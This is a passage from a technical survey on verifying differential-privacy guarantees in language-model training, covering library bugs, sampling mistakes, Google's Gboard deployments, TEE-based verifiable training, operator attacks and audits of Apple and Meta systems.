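| High | High | The attack works and the bound permits it | Add noise, limit how often each person contributes, or change the training settings, then audit again |

The Stack Overflow model belongs in the third row. If a company trained such a model but published the intermediate versions or let clients return often, the low measurement would no longer apply, and the bound of 300 would offer no protection.

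## Checking that a deployed system delivers its stated guarantee

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm, and the code a company deploys may not implement that algorithm correctly. The guarantee fails if the code adds too little noise, clips at the wrong point, selects data differently than the analysis assumes or lets a phone take part too often. These faults are easy to overlook because the model still works, and often works better than it would with the correct amount of noise.

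### Noise that was 4,096 times too small

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code for backpropagation clipping in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. This variant of DP training clips the signals that pass through each layer of a network instead of each example's finished gradient. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of $10^{-5}$.

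To test a claimed epsilon of 0.21, the auditors gave one image a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had trained on the image whenever its error on the image fell below a threshold. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. Applying Clopper-Pearson limits to these counts gives a lower bound on epsilon of 2.79, with at most a one in ten billion chance that the bound is too high. The auditors had chosen the image and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded, so the choice did not bias the result. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

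The faulty code averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. The noise calculation assumed that this division came after clipping. It therefore put one image's maximum influence at 0.01/4,096 instead of 0.01, and the noise was too small by the same factor. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other DP implementations with very similar mistakes. They recommend checking that the gradient of a whole batch is never longer than the batch size times the claimed maximum for one example, a check that this code failed.

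The audit found the fault but greatly understated it. On the exact Gaussian curve, an epsilon of 0.21 corresponds to a mu of about 0.06. With 4,096 times less noise, mu is above 200, which gives practically no privacy protection. If the developers had claimed an epsilon of 3 for the same models, a measurement of 2.79 would not have revealed the fault. Either a correct system or a badly broken one can produce a result below the formal epsilon.

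### Comparing two runs inside the code

Auditing by training thousands of models is slow, and a failed audit doesn't show which line of code is wrong. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) present a tool for testing DP software. It runs a program on one dataset and records the input and output of each noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random choices, but makes each of those steps return the output recorded in the first run.

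Everything outside the noise-adding steps should now be identical in both runs. If it isn't, private data is influencing a part of the program that the privacy analysis treats as independent of that data. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the program declares. Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. The input to the noise-adding step is 6 with three records and 8 with four. The difference of 2 exposes the error after two runs. If the tester doesn't trust a noise-adding step, the tool can run that step alone many times and estimate its leakage.

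Cebere and colleagues report 13 violations across 12 open-source libraries. Most of the affected code analyses tables or generates synthetic data, but the errors could occur in language-model training too:

| Software | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then computes the result from the original data | One outlier can change the result by any amount |
| Diffprivlib | Ignores a feature's upper limit when setting the noise | Too little noise |
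| Synthcity | Allows the noise scale to reach zero | Publishes the exact value |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy steps but counts the cost of one | Up to twice the reported epsilon |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records to scale each training step | Leaks information about the size of small datasets |

Opacus is the most relevant library here because developers use it to train neural networks with DP-SGD. The fault is small for large datasets, but someone had reported a similar one more than two years earlier and it was still there. Invalid numbers were a more widespread problem. The check for whether a value is above the clipping limit returns false when the value is "not a number", so such a value can pass through clipping unchanged. Of the libraries tested for this, only Google's general DP library handled such values correctly throughout.

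One of the listed bugs, in SmartNoise SQL, made the reported epsilon larger than necessary, which reduced accuracy unnecessarily but did not put anyone's privacy at risk. The tool found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two other libraries for DP training, but that result covers only the datasets and program paths tested. The test could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the auditors stopped at the first bug they found in each faulty implementation.

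### Sampling, rounding and returning phones

A developer can also run bug-free code for the wrong algorithm, for instance by training on shuffled batches but calculating epsilon for independent sampling. Each example appears exactly once in a shuffled pass, so an attacker who finds no trace of Alice's message in 99 of 100 batches knows that it can only be in the last one. With independent sampling, the message might not be in any of the batches.

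In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between shuffling and independent sampling. They trained a small image classifier on shuffled data but calculated its epsilon as if the sampling had been independent, which gave 1.0. The measured lower bound was 3.46 with batches of 100 images and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so the test would have missed the mistake at the larger batch size. Some programs form the batches first and shuffle only their order, which is worse. In that case, a claimed epsilon of 0.1 gave a measured value of 1.00. The largest gaps required small batches and an attacker who could insert gradients, but a DP guarantee is supposed to hold under those conditions too.

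In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for training with several passes through the data. They also built a method for sampling independently at scale, which lets developers run the algorithm the proof describes instead of approximating it.

Secure aggregation can push an update past its clipping limit. The protocol adds whole numbers, so each phone has to round its update, and rounding can make the update longer. A million values of 0.4 have a combined length of 400. If random rounding turns 40% of them into 1 and the rest into 0, the length becomes about 632. If the server set its noise for a length of 400, the noise would be too small for the stated guarantee. Xu and colleagues describe how phones in Google's keyboard system first multiply their updates by a large factor to make the rounding error relatively small. The phones then repeat the random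 rounding until the result is within a fixed limit, and the noise calculation uses that limit.

Phones that return too often are harder to rule out. If the analysis allows three appearances and a faulty timer permits twelve, mu doubles even with independent noise. The minimum gap between appearances is also easy to get wrong, because the analysis counts it in rounds and a phone's timer measures hours. For the first Spanish model, a 24-hour timer produced a gap of at least 313 rounds, but it would have guaranteed only about half that if training had run at half the speed. Google therefore calculated the gap from the times at which rounds finished.

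### Google's keyboard, 2022 to 2024

Google's keyboard, Gboard, has the most detailed public record of DP training on users' text:

| Date | Models | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Spanish next-word model for Spain | Rho of 0.81, or an epsilon of 8.9 |
| May 2023 | More than twenty models, including every neural next-word model | Rho between 0.2 and 2 |
| June 2023 | US English next-word model, with secure aggregation | Rho of 0.25, down from 1.31 |
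| February 2024 | More than 30 models in at least 7 languages and 15 countries | Epsilon between 0.994 and 13.69 |

The epsilons are for a delta of $10^{-10}$. McMahan and Thakurta wrote that, to their knowledge, the 2022 model was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal guarantee. An earlier Spanish model, from the 2020 planted-phrase study, had passed attack tests but had no meaningful bound.

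Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, describe how Google reached an epsilon below 1. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of the 2,000 rounds, and the large population made it possible to limit each phone to at most two rounds. In Spain, which has fewer users, better noise and participation settings lowered epsilon from 8.9 to 5.37, and matrix-factorisation noise lowered it to 3.42. Google's live comparisons found that its DP models performed about as well as earlier neural models without DP, or significantly better than the older non-neural ones.

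The range still includes weak guarantees. Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 10 reasonable and 1 strong, so the model at 13.69 does not meet even the reasonable standard. Each figure also covers only one model. If Alice's phone helped train all three of those Spanish models, adding their epsilons gives a total of 17.7. Tighter accounting would lower this total, but it would still be higher than any of the three published figures.

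Until 2026, outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Google published its algorithms and accounting code, and a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the device, but nobody outside the company could confirm what the server ran. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* lists the internal safeguards: the server did not log individual updates, code changes were reviewed, and only approved engineers could open the intermediate models. These are sensible precautions against mistakes and curious employees, but they don't give a user who doubts Google any proof of what the server ran.

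### Encrypted text and a published program

In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a new system that lets outsiders check the server's part. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs) and works as follows:

1. A phone prepares its training data and fetches an encryption key, together with an access policy that names the only programs allowed to use the data.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists both the policy and the software of the key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
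3. It encrypts the data, binds it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE that runs exactly the software named in the policy.
5. The program trains the model with clipping and noise, and releases only the noisy results.

The training text now leaves the phone in encrypted form, which would not count as federated learning under the original definition. In 2024, Google proposed a new definition based on whether clients control who may process their data and how. Privacy therefore depends less on where the text is stored and more on whether the encryption and the trusted execution environments (TEEs) work.

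The policy contains the full text of the training program, so anyone can read how it clips, adds noise and calculates the privacy loss. In the sample policy that Daly and colleagues print, the program stops with an error if rho would exceed 0.58. An outsider can verify a limit like this in advance, but the exact rho of a run also depends on values known only later, such as the number of uploads.

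Collecting the data first also improved training. For a Japanese model, the system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, about twice the number of devices that the older system had included. For English, Google compared a model from the new system with its production model in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group:

| | Production model | Model trained in TEEs |
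|---|---|---|
| Rho | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Epsilon at a delta of $10^{-10}$ (exact Gaussian calculation) | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Typing speed and corrections by users | Baseline | No notable change |

The paper's abstract claims better accuracy, but this test supports only equal quality with a stronger guarantee. The "3x smaller privacy budget" refers to rho, while epsilon falls by a little less than half. An epsilon of 4.1 is a much weaker guarantee than the 0.994 that Google had announced for Portuguese two years earlier. Outsiders can check this guarantee, which is new.

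### Attacks by the operator

Publishing the program is not enough to show that a system delivers its guarantee, because the operator could still misuse a correct program. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacks that such a system has to prevent. An operator could run the same analysis 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, which would cut the noise to a tenth. Reusing the same noise each time would be worse, because the operator could run the analysis with and without Alice's data and subtract the results to get her exact contribution. An operator could also submit 50 copies of her upload, which would shift the result by 50 times the amount the noise is meant to hide.

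The key service therefore tracks how the program has used the data. Suppose the program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart only from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. Restarting from an earlier state would release the round 200 model a second time with different noise.

Repeating a training round is especially dangerous when the noise is correlated across rounds. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) point out that a dishonest server could repeat a round of DP-FTRL with different groups of clients, some of them fake, without the phones noticing. This could reveal the noise from earlier rounds and the updates it was hiding. In their design, a trusted execution environment produces a proof of what the server has done so far, and randomly chosen phones check it before the round can finish.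 They estimate that a forged proof would pass with a probability of around one in 100 million.

Fake clients are less of a threat to Google's new system than to systems in which each client adds part of the noise, because the trusted execution environment (TEE) adds all of it. A user's privacy guarantee holds even if every other upload is fake.

### What users still have to trust

The largest remaining assumption is that the hardware is secure. Eichner and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machines, flaws in the processors, and side channels such as the timing of operations or patterns of memory access. Daly and colleagues acknowledge known limitations in current TEEs. An operator would have to break or exploit the hardware to read the uploads, which is much harder than reading a log file, but Google runs the machines and so has physical access to them. The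 key service also enforces the uploaded data's expiry date only on a best-effort basis.

What happens on the phone is also hard to verify, because TEEs are not widely available on phones and an app that includes the open-source client code may itself be closed source. Users must trust that the app prepares the right data and performs the checks before uploading. The log proves which code ran, but someone still has to read the published program to catch errors such as dividing by the batch size in the wrong place.

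Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. Much larger models need graphics processors, and many of those in use have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which ordinary graphics processors compute and clip the gradients, while a TEE on the main processor generates the noise and recomputes a random selection of the results. This took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than unverified DP training, whereas running everything inside the TEE took 8 to 9 times as long. The random checks are very likely to catch frequent cheating but may miss a trainer who cheats in only a few steps. Ge and colleagues found that manipulating up to 50 steps brought little benefit in the attacks they tried, but they don't claim this holds for every attack.

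### What Apple and Meta disclose

Apple has used differential privacy for device analytics since 2016 without publishing the code that adds the noise. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), researchers reverse-engineered the system and asked Apple to release the code and state how quickly privacy loss accumulates. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues still had to work from the compiled programs for *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (2026). They found violations in 5 of the 9 mechanisms they tested on macOS, affecting 87% of the data collection in one version of the system and 68% in a later one.

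Some of the faults came from how computers store decimal numbers. A poorly implemented noise generator can produce certain values from one input that it could never produce from another, so a single output may reveal the input. Every mechanism that relied on such noise failed to meet its advertised guarantee. In other cases, the configuration had switched off the noise on the device, which exposed individual records to anyone with access to the logs before aggregation. Chourasia and colleagues could decode private details, including visited web domains, from iPhone logs that had leaked online.

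This audit concerned usage statistics, so it is not direct evidence about language models that Apple trains on users' text. It is relevant because the faults were in deployed software and outsiders could find them only by reverse engineering. Apple is more open about Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on users' requests. But according to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2026)*, the company has released only part of the source code, and researchers cannot rebuild the programs to confirm that they match it. The service also does not train models.

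Meta's federated learning system, Papaya, combines the phones' updates inside TEEs. Eichner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Papaya gives outsiders no way to verify this, and that Apple had not published the phone or server code of its federated system. They work for a competitor, and Meta or Apple may have disclosed more since then. On the evidence here, only Google lets outsiders check which training program may use people's text.

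### What a privacy claim should state

An epsilon without its context can't be checked. The next table lists what a developer should report, and fills it in for Google's Portuguese model of 2024:

| Item | What to state | Portuguese model for Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One text, one device or one person | One device, with all its text |
| Epsilon and delta | Both numbers, and rho or mu so that others can convert them | 0.994 at a delta of $10^{-10}$ |
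| Participation limit | Most rounds per client, shortest gap and how the system enforces them | At most 2 of 2,000 rounds |
| Attacker | What the attacker sees, and who has to be honest | Anyone who sees the models; Google's server must add the noise correctly |
| Software | Which code ran, and who can confirm it | Published algorithms; no proof of what the server ran |
| Audit design | Canaries, attack, attacker's access and choice of threshold | No attack result in the announcement |
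| Confidence level | Estimate or lower bound, its confidence, and the highest value the test could return | None, without an audit |

The upper rows of the table list the information needed for a proof, and Google reports it well. The last two rows are empty even for one of the strongest guarantees announced for a production language model. An audit is less urgent at an epsilon of 0.994 than at 13.69, but it could still reveal a coding error.

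The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a similar view in SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees, finalized in 2025. The guidelines present a guarantee as a pyramid with epsilon and the privacy unit at the top. These depend on the layers below, which include correct algorithms and software, assumptions about whom to trust, and ordinary security. A small epsilon gives little protection if an employee can read the raw data. The guidelines are voluntary and do not specify what value of epsilon makes a system acceptable.

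Under European law, a separate question is whether the finished model still counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board mentions differential privacy as a useful measure, but it also asks for documented tests against attacks such as membership inference, extraction and reconstruction.

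The formal bound for the 2022 Spanish keyboard model implies that the model is very unlikely to single out a random nine-digit number typed by only one person, but it gives little protection to a phone number that five relatives have typed. To argue that the real likelihood of singling out such a number is insignificant, the company would need extraction tests with secrets that several people have typed. A regulator could judge those tests only if the company reported how it ran them.
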